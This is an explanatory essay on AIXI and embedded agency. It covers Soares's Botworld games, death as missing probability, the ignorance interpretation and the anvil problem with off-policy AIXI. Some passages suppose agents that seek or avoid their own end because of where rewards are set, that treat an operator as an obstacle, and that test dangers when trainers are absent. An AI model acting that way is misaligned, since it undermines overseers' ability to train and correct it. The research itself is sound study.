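Soares's game has two squares and lasts five steps. The player programs a robot called Rob, which starts on the left square with cargo worth 100 cents, or 1 dollar. Another robot, Omega, is on the right square. It carries cargo worth 100 dollars and has shields that Rob cannot break in time. Rob's score is the value of everything that robots on the left square hold at the end. Omega will trade by dropping its cargo in the third step if Rob has committed itself to dropping its own in the same step. Rob can then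 pick up the 100-dollar cargo in the fourth step and carry it back to the left square in the fifth.

To decide whether Rob has made a commitment, Omega reads only the first eight registers of Rob's computer and doesn't try to simulate Rob's program, which might be enormous. The registers must contain a short, fixed piece of code that waits for a step, orders Rob to drop its cargo, and waits again. The code may then start any other program stored in the remaining registers. Rob therefore has to replace the program it is running with this code for long enough to satisfy Omega.

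A simple robot with fixed instructions wins the game. Soares then imagines the same computer running AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI with bounded time and program length, and playing the game repeatedly so that it can learn. It never gets the large reward, even by accident, because AIXI*tl* chooses only what goes into Rob's output register. Omega's condition concerns the registers that hold the program, and these still hold AIXI*tl* at every step. The full AIXI would fail for the same reason in a version of Botworld with uncomputable robots. Hutter's result that AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any agent within its bounds does not apply to this game, because it assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's output.

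Several readers disputed what the example proves. One argued that the fault lay in the mechanism that turns AIXI*tl*'s output into physical events, since no program could succeed with a bad enough mechanism. A robot that was unable to move right would lose this game however clever it was. Humans would do no better, since nobody can turn their own brain into a fixed list of commands by willpower. Soares replied that human limitations are no reason to stop caring about the problem, and that an ideal agent should be able to win.

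The obvious repair is to connect AIXI*tl*'s output to its program registers. Soares pointed out that the resulting machine is AIXI*tl* only in the first step. It plans as if it will always be AIXI*tl*, but its outputs replace it with something else, and none of the theorems about AIXI*tl* apply to what follows. A critic of his example agreed that such a machine would do badly, but argued that this is because it would start with no information about self-modification and would almost certainly replace itself with something useless. On this view, the robot with fixed instructions wins because its designer knew the rules, and an agent that has to learn them can win only if it can't easily break itself.

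Another reader found a more ingenious arrangement, in which AIXI*tl* runs as a "virtual" agent whose outputs are whole programs. In each cycle the computer saves a backup of AIXI*tl*, runs the program it has chosen, and then reloads the backup. The programs are written in a language in which every program halts. They have no access to the backup, and each ends with the instruction to reload it. From AIXI*tl*'s point of view, it observes a robot, picks a program for it, and observes it again, which is an ordinary loop of actions and percepts. The machine as a whole rewrites its own code and could meet Omega's condition if the backup fits outside the first eight registers.

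This is a good answer to the claim that no machine running AIXI*tl* can rewrite its code. It works because the designer moves the boundary to where the game does not affect it. AIXI*tl* still has no control over the backup and, as the reader admitted, does not understand that it might die. The original problem would return if Omega objected to the backup or an accident erased it.

Another reply was that AIXI's hypotheses include worlds where, after a certain moment, its own actions have no effect and those of another program are used instead. Such a hypothesis describes self-modification well enough from the outside, so AIXI might learn to plan for a successor. But the successor must be computable and AIXI is not, so AIXI can never regard the successor as itself. To be useful, the hypothesis must also have a high probability before the first modification, when the agent has not yet seen any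 evidence of what a modification does. The defender of this reply acknowledged the difficulty and suggested giving the agent a guardian, or built-in instincts for self-preservation, until it has learned enough.

Soares allowed that one could keep AIXI outside the world as a standard and score real agents by how close they come to it. But the usual measure of this kind, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, also assumes that agents are separate from their environments, and Soares did not know how to adapt it in general.

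Another of his games does not require anyone to read code. Rob and Omega can each cooperate and receive 2 points. Rob can also exploit Omega, which gives Rob 3 points and Omega none, but working out how takes a long computation. If Omega defects, both receive 1 point whatever Rob does. Omega can measure the temperature of Rob's computer, and it defects whenever the computer heats up. A sensible Rob would avoid long computations and take the 2 points. AIXI*tl* runs through a vast number of programs before every action, so its computer heats up each time and it receives 1 point.

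One reader suggested that Rob could keep its computer hot in every round and cooperate anyway. The temperature would then carry no information, and Omega might give up its rule. That could work against an Omega that adapts, but the Omega in this game never changes its rule.

The 2011 models can represent the trade with Omega, because an agent that outputs its next program as part of its action can give Omega the code it wants to see. They cannot represent the heat from the agent's computation, because the agent computes on a device outside the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removed the device and had the environment perform all of the agent's computations. Soares preferred models of this kind for studying self-modification, and *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) used a similar one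 to examine agents that approve a change to themselves only after finding a proof about it.

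## Death as missing probability

Every model so far keeps sending percepts to an agent after its death. AIXI's own beliefs allow for the percepts to stop, because the probabilities that $\xi$ gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. Earlier authors had mostly tolerated this shortfall as a side effect of the halting problem. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, interprets it as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. Without changing AIXI's definition, the paper works out how an agent with such beliefs treats its own death.

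### A loop that stops

After history $h$ and action $a$, the semimeasure loss of an environment $\nu$ is

$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha).$$

Martin, Everitt and Hutter define death as the event that the true environment $\mu$ returns no percept, so the probability of dying after action $a$ is $L_\mu(ha)$. They call this death because a policy accepts only histories that end with a percept, so without a new percept the agent never acts again. The definition can represent any pattern of risks, since there is always a semimeasure with exactly those losses. AIXI does not know $\mu$, so it has to rely on its own estimate, $L_\xi(ha)$.

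Death can also be defined as a state that the agent enters and never leaves. AIXI's theory uses histories instead of states, so Martin and his co-authors represent this state with a "death percept", which the environment repeats forever whatever the agent does. The two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises value, provided the death percept has a reward of 0. To prove this, they construct a second environment $\mu'$ that copies $\mu$ but returns the death percept with probability $L_\mu(ha)$, so that its probabilities add up to one. Histories without the death percept have the same probabilities and rewards in both environments, and the death percept adds no reward, so every policy has the same value in $\mu$ and $\mu'$. The agent therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although its program contains no reference to death.

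The result requires the recursive value function, which counts the rewards the agent received before the end. Hutter's original infinite-horizon value counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter show the difference with a world in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while the other gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$ and leads to an endless future with no further reward. An agent that uses the original value chooses the second action, because the reward of 1 belongs to a history that ends.

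### Moving the zero of the reward scale

Adding a constant to every reward normally has no effect on which policy is best, because all courses of action last equally long and gain the same amount. In a semimeasure, some courses of action end early and collect the constant fewer times. If a policy has an expected total reward of $V$ and expects to receive $N$ more percepts, adding $c$ to every reward changes its value to

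$$V+cN.$$

With discounting, $N$ weights each percept by its discount factor. A positive constant in effect rewards staying alive, and a negative one penalizes it.

Suppose an agent has at most ten steps left and can end its life at once. If it lives, it earns 0.4 per step, so living is worth 4 and death is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, each step earns $-0.6$ and living is worth $-6$. Death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. The table adds a third option, a gamble in which the agent dies immediately with probability ½ and otherwise earns 0.9 per step for ten steps.

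| Option | Rewards raised by 1 | Original rewards | Rewards lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live safely at 0.4 per step | 14 | 4 | $-6$ |
| Take the gamble | 9.5 | 4.5 | $-0.5$ |

The best option is different in each column, although the world and the differences between the rewards are the same throughout.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove two theorems about the extreme cases, for an agent that knows the true environment. An action that leads to certain death has value 0, because the value formula multiplies every later reward by the probability of a percept, which is 0 after death. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids the fatal action whenever another action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, every action that might leave the agent alive has a value below 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. The theorems cover only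 certain and immediate death. In the middle column, an agent with positive rewards still accepts an even chance of dying.

The range of rewards therefore determines how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself. Unlike the survival agent, whose only goal is to survive, this agent avoids or seeks death as a by-product of where its designer put the zero. The designer can remove the effect by adding an explicit death state whose reward shifts with the others. In the example, death would then give a reward of $-1$ in each of the ten steps, for a total of $-10$. Living safely would be worth $-6$ and the gamble $-5.5$, so the agent would rank the three options as it did with the original rewards.

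Martin and his co-authors tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. If all its rewards were negative, an agent would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. Unlike other tripwires, this one doesn't require the designer to specify a forbidden condition that a clever agent might get around. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that it would be hard to give it a fairly safe way to destroy itself. The device would also make the agent less useful, since no theorem guarantees that it will finish its task before it dies. An operator who keeps the agent running to get work out of it is an obstacle to its goal of ending its percepts.

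### Why survivors come to feel safe

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its world is, and it can only learn while it is alive. An environment is safe if its semimeasure loss is always zero, and risky otherwise. Every risky environment $\mu$ in which no action is certain to be fatal has a safe counterpart, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, obtained by rescaling the probabilities of the next percepts to sum to one. This keeps the relative probabilities of the percepts the same and changes only the probability that any percept arrives.

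Each percept that arrives is evidence for the safe version. The risky environment gave it only $1-L_\mu(ha)$ times the probability that the safe one did, so by Bayes's rule

$$\frac{w_\mu(hae)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(hae)}=\bigl(1-L_\mu(ha)\bigr)\,\frac{w_\mu(h)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h)}.$$

The ratio never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a real risk. Suppose each step in the risky environment carries a 10% risk of death, and the agent initially considers that environment eight times as probable as the safe one. After 20 steps the two are about equally probable, since $8\times0.9^{20}\approx0.97$. In the risky environment, the agent had only a 12% chance of surviving that long. Only its death would have favoured the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

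Martin, Everitt and Hutter call this an observation selection effect. The agent applies Bayes's rule correctly. If many agents started out, with eight in risky worlds for every one in a safe world, the survivors after 20 steps would be split about evenly between risky and safe worlds. But an agent in the risky world becomes more confident that its world is safe with every danger it survives, and its behaviour moves further from that of an agent that knows the risk.

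In the limit, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero even if the true chance does not, provided $\mu$ is computable. The proof uses Solomonoff's bound, which implies that if $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ generated the percepts, the expected sum of squared differences between the predictions of $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ and $\xi$ would be finite. The risky $\mu$ never gives a history more probability than $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ does, so the expected sum under $\mu$ is finite too. If the risk stays at 10% forever, no agent survives to reach the limit, so the step-by-step result matters more because it applies to agents that live for only a few steps.

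These conclusions cover only the actions that AIXI takes. Martin and his co-authors imagine a world with a cliff, where walking on is always safe and jumping is always fatal. With non-negative rewards, an agent that assigns a high enough probability to dying from a jump never jumps. Surviving the walk gives it no evidence about the cliff, so it can go on believing forever that a jump would kill it. A cautious agent may therefore keep a belief in danger that it would lose by taking risks and surviving. The anvil problem includes the question of how an agent could learn that damage is dangerous without dying.

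### The end of percepts and the end of a machine

AIXI's missing probability comes from programs that stop printing percepts. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* objects to an account of AIXI's death that overlooked programs that print finitely many percepts and then run forever without printing another. So AIXI's hypotheses include worlds in which its experience ends. Whether it ends because something destroyed the agent's computer is a separate question.

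A very short program can print ordinary percepts until step 1,000,000 and then stop. It has considerable weight because a million is easy to describe, even if nothing threatens the machine at that step. More generally, a program needs the least extra code to stop after a history that is simple to specify. The history leading up to the computer's destruction may be one of these, but there are many others.

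AIXI can also predict the destruction of its computer without predicting an end to its percepts. Its hypotheses describe a stream of percepts and need not include the fact that AIXI runs on that computer. After an accident, the stream might continue with a black image and a reward of 0, or show the room as before while the agent's actions no longer have any effect. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, black images that always carry 0 have the same value as missing probability. If the designer then lowers all rewards by 1 and the agent expects the black images to carry $-1$, destruction becomes the worst outcome, whereas an end to the percepts would be the best. The agent's attitude to an accident depends on which of these hypotheses has the most weight.

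Interpreting the missing probability as death removes one part of AIXI's boundary, the assumption that a percept follows every action. The environment still cannot alter the agent's policy, which maximises perfectly until the percepts stop. The missing probability therefore cannot represent damage that leaves the agent running but makes it choose badly.

### Rescaling the probabilities to one

The rescaling that turns $\mu$ into $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ could also be used to remove the missing probability from the agent's beliefs. If the next percept is 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, dividing by 0.8 gives 0.625 and 0.375. Adding a constant to all rewards then doesn't change the agent's choices, but the agent also ignores any risk that its beliefs expressed as missing probability. In the earlier example, the agent would value the gamble at 9 instead of 4.5, because it would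 ignore the 0.5 probability of death, and it would take the gamble in all three columns. The rescaling is undefined when death is certain, because it would mean dividing by zero. This never happens to AIXI's mixture, which gives every percept some probability.

Normalising works better for prediction. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, while the other bits can be arbitrary, even uncomputable. Solomonoff's original guarantee doesn't cover these sequences, because they may not come from any computable distribution. The paper proves that the normalised predictor still learns to predict the repeated bits, assigning them a probability that approaches 1. The same holds for any pattern that a program can recognise and predict without error. The unnormalised predictor fails on some of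 these sequences.

The failure matters for interpreting the missing probability as death. The unnormalised predictor never gives the wrong bit more probability than the normalised one does, so it too learns to rule out the wrong bit. Its probability for the right bit doesn't approach 1 because the missing probability does not go away. An agent that took this for a risk of death would keep expecting to die at some of the repeated bits, however many it had survived. The theorem that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero doesn't apply here, because it requires a computable environment. On these sequences, the missing probability makes more sense as a defect in the predictor than as a forecast of death.

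### Missing probability as ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, develops this second interpretation. When a program stops printing, the agent can conclude that this hypothesis makes no further predictions, rather than that the world has ended. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, and propose treating it as total ignorance about what comes next.

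They borrow the method from the theory of imprecise probability, which represents incomplete knowledge by a whole set of probability distributions, called a credal set. Here the set contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. One can picture the missing probability at some history as a lump that each distribution in the set spreads over the continuations of that history in its own way. To choose an action, the agent needs a single value for the whole set. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a utility function $u$ that is never negative, it is

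$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db,$$

where $\nu(u\ge b)$ is the probability that the semimeasure guarantees to a utility of at least $b$. It includes a missing lump only if every possible continuation reaches that level.

Suppose one percept has probability 0.5 and utility 1, another has probability 0.3 and utility 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 is missing. A utility of at least 0.4 is certain, which contributes 0.4. Anything above 0.4 is guaranteed only with probability 0.5, so the range from 0.4 to 1 contributes $0.5\times0.6=0.3$. The Choquet integral is the sum, 0.7. Assigning all the missing probability to the worse percept gives the same result, $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.4=0.7$. In general, the Choquet integral for a semimeasure like AIXI's is the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the credal set. If the missing 0.2 meant death with a utility of 0, the expected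 utility would be 0.62.

The difference can reverse a decision. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a probability of ½ that no percept comes. The reward in step $t$ counts with weight $2^{-t}$, so an agent that always takes action 1 gets $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$. If the missing probability is death, always taking action 2 is worth

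$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2=\frac23,$$

where the second factor is the probability of still receiving percepts at step $t$. If it is ignorance, the worst continuation pays the lowest possible reward, which is 1. The agent then expects at least 1 in every step, plus another 1 for as long as percepts come, and the value is $1+\tfrac13=\tfrac43$.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
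|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Rescaled to one | 1 | 2 |

The third row illustrates a theorem that the Choquet integral equals the recursive value function if rewards are never negative and 0 is among the possible rewards. The worst possible future is then an endless series of zeros, which is worth the same as death. The two interpretations therefore lead to the same behaviour with AIXI's usual rewards. The second and third rows also show that adding a possible reward that this environment never gives changes the agent's choice, which is an awkward feature of the method.

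Under the ignorance interpretation, the agent no longer switches from self-preservation to suicide when the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. The lowest possible reward falls from 0 to $-1$, and so does the reward at each step of the worst continuation. In the ten-step example, an immediate end to the predictions is now worth $-10$ and living safely is worth $-6$, so the agent still prefers living safely, by the same margin of 4. The theorem about suicidal agents thus depends on fixing the value of an ended history at 0.

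### Utility over whole histories

Wyeth and Hutter also replace the sum of rewards with a general utility function. Under the death interpretation, this function has to assign a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one, because the agent's experience may end at any point. They show that AIXI's beliefs and a policy together determine a unique ordinary probability distribution over all these histories, in which the probability of ending at a given history is the semimeasure loss there. The agent can then maximise expected utility in the usual sense, and a designer can give death any utility instead of the implicit 0. The Choquet integral corresponds to giving a history that ends the utility of its worst infinite continuation.

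The utility function must be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines its utility. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy then exists. Without continuity, there may be none. In one of their examples, an agent can press a button once and receives a reward of $1-1/t$ for pressing it in step $t$, with no discounting. The agent should press at some point, but waiting one more step always gives a larger reward.

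Their main result on computability favours the ignorance interpretation. If the utility function is continuous and a program can approximate both it and the environment from below, then a program can also approximate the optimal Choquet value from below. The idea of the proof is to value each history by the worst continuation of its first $n$ steps. These values never fall as $n$ grows, and a program can evaluate more and more policies in parallel while recording the best value found so far.

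Under the death interpretation, a program may be unable to approximate the value function from below. The probability of ending at a particular history is the probability of reaching it minus the probability of going on from it. A program can approximate both from below, but raising its estimate of the second lowers the difference, so it cannot approximate the difference from below in the same way. The problem does not arise for AIXI's usual rewards, where the two value functions are equal, but it does arise, for example, when all the rewards are negative.

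The practical gain is modest. Leike and Hutter's proof that an $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI is limit computable needs only limit computable values, so values with stronger computability properties do not improve that result. Approximation from below also generally fails once the agent conditions its beliefs on a history, although a policy that was optimal at the start remains optimal except after histories of probability zero. The result can help prove that AIXI*tl* converges to AIXI, depending on the strength of the proof system that AIXI*tl* uses. *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth's own summary, describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs and says that any application to safety is much further off.

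Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the gap as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and they mention the search for a well-founded way of normalising as an alternative. One argument for some pessimism is that an agent cannot steer the parts of the future it cannot predict, so those parts will probably turn out worse than the parts it controls. That supports expecting a mediocre outcome, whereas the Choquet integral assumes the worst possible one. Without the death interpretation, AIXI also loses its only built-in way to represent its own end. It would have to predict the destruction of its computer as one more event in its stream of percepts, such as a camera image going black.

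## The anvil problem and a version of AIXI that recomputes its past actions

An agent needs some way to learn that damage to its computer is dangerous before the damage kills it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that AIXI has no way to learn this, a flaw known as the anvil problem. In a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, he predicted that AIXI and AIXI*tl* would at some point drop an anvil on their own heads to see what happened, because some hypothesis would promise a reward for doing so and neither agent could conceive of an outside event changing how it computes.

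Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, traces the problem to the tapes that connect the agent to its environment. If the two can only exchange symbols, the environment can harm the agent only by sending it unwelcome ones. But a volcano harms a robot by melting it, whatever the robot's sensors report. Bensinger also mentions a pill that erases memories. People can easily imagine one, but an agent that models the world as a source of symbols has no hypothesis in which anything alters its memory except through the symbols it receives.

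### What AIXI can't believe and how it would behave

The anvil problem combines two claims: that AIXI can't hold a certain belief about itself, and that it would therefore behave badly. The arguments for the first claim are much stronger.

*Solomonoff Cartesianism* points out that no amount of evidence can convince AIXI that it exists, because AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class. AIXI*tl* has the same problem because it is too large for the class of programs it considers. Better sensors would not solve this. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger debates Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, who suggests attaching a scanner that reads AIXI*tl*'s transistors and adds the results to its percepts. The agent could learn a great deal about the machine by learning to predict the scanner's output, but its formula would still evaluate actions as if an intact maximiser with an intact memory will make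 every later choice.

However, AIXI can come close to the missing belief. An AIXI specialist who replied anonymously to Bensinger pointed out that any environment can be modified so that, after step 718 for example, choosing one action has the effect of another. The robot might then choose to stretch out its left arm and find that its right arm moves. If a program can compute the change, AIXI's hypothesis class includes the modified environment. AIXI can therefore represent losing control of its body, but not damage to the reasoning that chooses its actions.

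No comparable argument supports the claim about behaviour, and Wyeth remarked that he had never seen anyone argue it rigorously. One can't assume that AIXI would learn to protect itself, but that does not prove it would destroy itself. Wyeth suggested that a good approximation of AIXI might even conclude that a nearby computer runs something like AIXI and pursues the same reward. It would then have a reason to defend the computer as an ally, without ever regarding the computer as itself.

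One of Bensinger's readers argued that the anvil problem has little to do with self-knowledge. Any agent that learns by trial and error can make a fatal mistake in a world where mistakes are irreversible, as in Hutter's HeavenHell example. An agent with a perfect model of its own hardware would still drop the anvil on itself if it was wrong about what anvils do.

Bensinger answers that people don't have to learn everything from their own accidents. He can see others die, suffer brain damage or take drugs, and draw conclusions about himself because he considers himself the same kind of thing. AIXI could watch an anvil crush an identical robot and predict the position of every fragment, but it would have no such reason to apply the lesson to its own future choices. Bensinger doesn't claim to know what AIXI would expect after an anvil crushed its own body. It might expect to keep seeing the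 laboratory, or to see it better without the camera if dirt on the lens had often blurred its view. It might also expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body was gone.

### Souls, pain and punishment

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, because dualism is not a problem for people in practice. People historically believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. The reader who had compared the anvil to other fatal mistakes similarly argued that even those who claim to believe in souls know that drugs, injuries and illness can affect the mind, and act accordingly.

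Other readers objected that people avoid injury because it hurts. They pointed to people who can't feel pain, some of whom poke themselves in the eye to see how others react, or jump off a roof to impress their friends. Others keep walking on an injured foot until it becomes infected and has to be amputated. If people survive mainly because injury hurts, the fact that believers in souls survive does not show that AIXI would.

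Wyeth replied that designers can give AIXI an equivalent of pain by lowering its reward whenever its body is at risk. One reader doubted that anyone could explain to AIXI what its body is, since it starts without even knowing the laws of physics. Wyeth answered that no explanation is necessary, because sensors can send the pain signal from the start and the agent will learn to avoid whatever causes it long before it understands what the signal means. The reader accepted this.

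This answer implies that AIXI's beliefs alone may not protect it early on, though Wyeth thinks a sufficiently capable agent could eventually do without pain. He mentions both negative rewards and reductions in a positive reward as possible pain signals. Reductions seem safer, since lasting negative rewards can lead an agent to seek death.

Pain can only warn of dangers that the sensors register in time. Hutter has also suggested that a person watch AIXI and reward or punish it by pressing buttons, so that its reward falls as it begins to lift the anvil. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia defends this method, and Bensinger raises several objections:

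- A robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work near cliffs, so its trainers can't simply punish it for approaching them. They have to teach it the exact movements that would be fatal.
- The agent learns to avoid what its trainers consider dangerous. If it expects them to overlook an unfamiliar danger, it has no reason to avoid that danger.
- Small punishments may not outweigh the possibility of a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. To deter the agent, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn.
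- The agent will notice that its trainers' hands move towards the button before each punishment. It may then test the edge of the cliff when nobody is there, and find that nothing happens.

The last objection is the most serious because it comes from AIXI's strength as a learner. The trainers are teaching it a rule that holds only while they are present. Xia also proposes starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if something destroys its body. Bensinger replies that such a large false belief would probably distort the agent's other beliefs in unpredictable ways.

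Xia also suggests subjecting AIXI to changes in its hardware that are only just safe. An engineer might hold a magnet to a fuse and let AIXI see its right arm slow down. What AIXI learned from this would remain true after the engineers had left, since magnets affect circuits whether or not anyone is watching. Bensinger objects that some kinds of tampering would make the agent forget the tampering. Wyeth found a further difficulty with how AIXI interprets an action it did not choose.

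### Two ways to continue after an altered action

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil for some time before they realised that they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI. Apart from ties, maximising expected reward determines what AIXI does after every history that it could produce itself, but not what it does after an electrode has made its arm carry out an action that AIXI would not have chosen. In such a case, called action corruption, the agent chooses $a_t$ but the world responds to a different action, $a'_t$.

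The usual way to extend the definition is to accept the recorded actions and continue as well as possible from there. In Wyeth's video-game comparison, AIXI then acts as if it had been watching a foolish friend play before taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes reveal nothing about the rules of the game. The formula treats actions as inputs to the environment, so no hypothesis gains weight by predicting that a magnet would cause a certain action. This version of AIXI can undergo any number of harmless operations on its computer without learning from them that its actions depend on the computer.

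Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions and calculates what AIXI would have done. Let $\pi$ be AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties so that it always picks a single action. Given a sequence of percepts $e$, the recomputed actions are

$$a^*(e)_t:=\pi\bigl(a^*(e)_{<t}\,e_{<t}\bigr),$$

where the subscript $<t$ means everything before step $t$, and the actions and percepts alternate as in any history. The calculation starts with AIXI's first choice, combines it with the first percept to find the second choice, and continues to the present. The off-policy agent then acts on this reconstructed history:

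$$\pi_{\text{off}}(a'e_{<t}):=\pi\bigl(a^*(e)_{<t}\,e_{<t}\bigr).$$

The recorded actions $a'$ do not appear on the right-hand side. If something alters an action, the agent still treats the percept that follows as the result of the action it chose. It can then learn any difference between the chosen action and the one performed as a fact about the environment.

The change makes AIXI only slightly harder to approximate. An agent that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value remains limit computable, because the recomputed actions settle one after another. Wyeth estimates that the approximation takes about $t$ times as long to settle at step $t$.

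### A magnet and an anvil

Suppose a robot can either sort parcels for a reward of 0.1 per step or stand idle for no reward. Before giving it any powerful tools, its engineers sometimes hold a magnet to its computer just after it has chosen an action. The magnet makes the robot stand idle for one step and does no lasting harm. A camera shows the robot the magnet and its own arm.

| Step | Magnet in view | Action carried out | Recomputed action | Reward |
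|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Sort | Sort | 0.1 |
| 2 | Yes | Idle | Sort | 0 |
| 3 | No | Sort | Sort | 0.1 |
| 4 | Yes | Idle | Sort | 0 |

An agent that accepts the recorded actions uses the third column. Sorting always earned 0.1 and standing idle always earned 0, so the agent doesn't need the magnet to explain the rewards. The off-policy agent uses the fourth column, which shows that it chose to sort every time. Sorting failed exactly when the magnet was there, so the simplest explanation is that a magnet near that computer turns "sort" into "idle".

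The off-policy agent can then connect this to what it knows about other machines. If it has learned from ordinary data that magnets disturb circuits briefly and anvils crush them permanently, a hypothesis that applies the same laws to this computer needs little extra code, so it has a high weight. Under that hypothesis, an anvil would leave the robot idle forever.

Now suppose 100 steps remain and the robot could spend one dropping an anvil on its computer. Both agents assign a probability of 0.2 to hypotheses in which doing so earns a reward of 1. The first agent expects to keep sorting afterwards, because its record contains no evidence that it would stop. The off-policy agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to being idle for the rest of its life.

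| Agent | Value of leaving the anvil alone | Value of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the recorded actions | 10 | $0.2+9.9=10.1$ |
| Recomputes its actions | 10 | $0.2+0.1\times9.9=1.19$ |

The first agent drops the anvil, but the off-policy agent does not. The off-policy agent still can't represent the fact that the computer produces its choices. It believes that its choices will continue after the blow and that the world will stop carrying them out. This belief is false, but it leads to the same decision here as the true one would.

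Non-fatal damage also avoids the selection effect that makes survivors feel safe. The agent keeps receiving percepts when its action fails, so each failure is further evidence that interference is harmful.

### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth proves a general result about action corruption. Let $f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}a_t,e_{<t})$ be the probability that interference turns the chosen action $a_t$ into $a'_t$, given the actions carried out and the percepts received so far. If an agent follows policy $\pi$, the actions actually carried out follow the corrupted policy

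$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid a'e_{<t}):=\sum_{a_t}f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}a_t,e_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid a'e_{<t}).$$

One can also count the interference as part of the world. Combining the true environment $\mu$ with $f$ gives an extended environment, which receives the chosen actions, corrupts them, and responds to the result:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}):=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,e_{<i}).$$

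Write $\mu^\pi$ for the probabilities of histories when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\mu$. The theorem is

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'e_{1:t})=(\mu_f)^{\pi}\bigl(a^*(e)e_{1:t}\bigr).$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the off-policy agent receives the percepts $e_{1:t}$ while something corrupts its actions, and the right-hand side is the probability that ordinary AIXI receives them in the extended environment, where nothing interferes with its choices. For example, if a magnet turns "sort" into "idle" a quarter of the time, the off-policy agent does exactly as well as AIXI would in a world where sorting fails a quarter of the time.

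The proof starts with one particular sequence of corrupted actions. Its probability is the environment's part multiplied by the policy's part:

$$\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'e_{1:t})=\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{a_i}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,e_{<i})\,\pi_{\text{off}}(a_i\mid a'e_{<i}).$$

The off-policy agent chooses $a^*(e)_i$ with certainty at step $i$, whatever the earlier corrupted actions were. Each inner sum therefore has only one term that isn't zero, which leaves

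$$\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f\bigl(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a^*(e)_i,e_{<i}\bigr).$$

Summing this over all sequences $a'_{1:t}$ gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*(e)_{1:t})$, by the definition of $\mu_f$. AIXI's policy is deterministic and chooses the actions $a^*(e)$ when it sees these percepts, so this is also the right-hand side of the theorem. The argument would fail for an agent that accepts its recorded actions, because its choice at each step could depend on the earlier corruption. Different sequences $a'$ would then lead to different chosen actions, and their terms would not add up to a single value of $\mu_f$.

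Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two agents also have the same expected reward:

$$V^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\pi}_{\mu_f}.$$

Wyeth concludes that the off-policy agent deals optimally with computable action corruption. The theorem guarantees only that the corrupted agent does as well as AIXI would in the extended environment, and AIXI may explore too little there or start with a bad prior. The same result holds for any deterministic policy, even a foolish one, when its own recomputed actions replace AIXI's. Because the corruption is computable, AIXI's hypotheses include $\mu_f$ whenever they include $\mu$. Whether the agent avoids the anvil depends on what it learns about $\mu_f$ in time, which Wyeth addresses with an informal argument like the one about the magnet.

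An agent that ignores its recorded actions loses no information about its behaviour if it can observe what its body does, as in a mirror. Wyeth's corollary covers this case. Suppose each percept contains an image of the action carried out, and that one can always recover the action from the image. Only one sequence of actions is then compatible with the percepts, so the sum in the theorem reduces to a single term.

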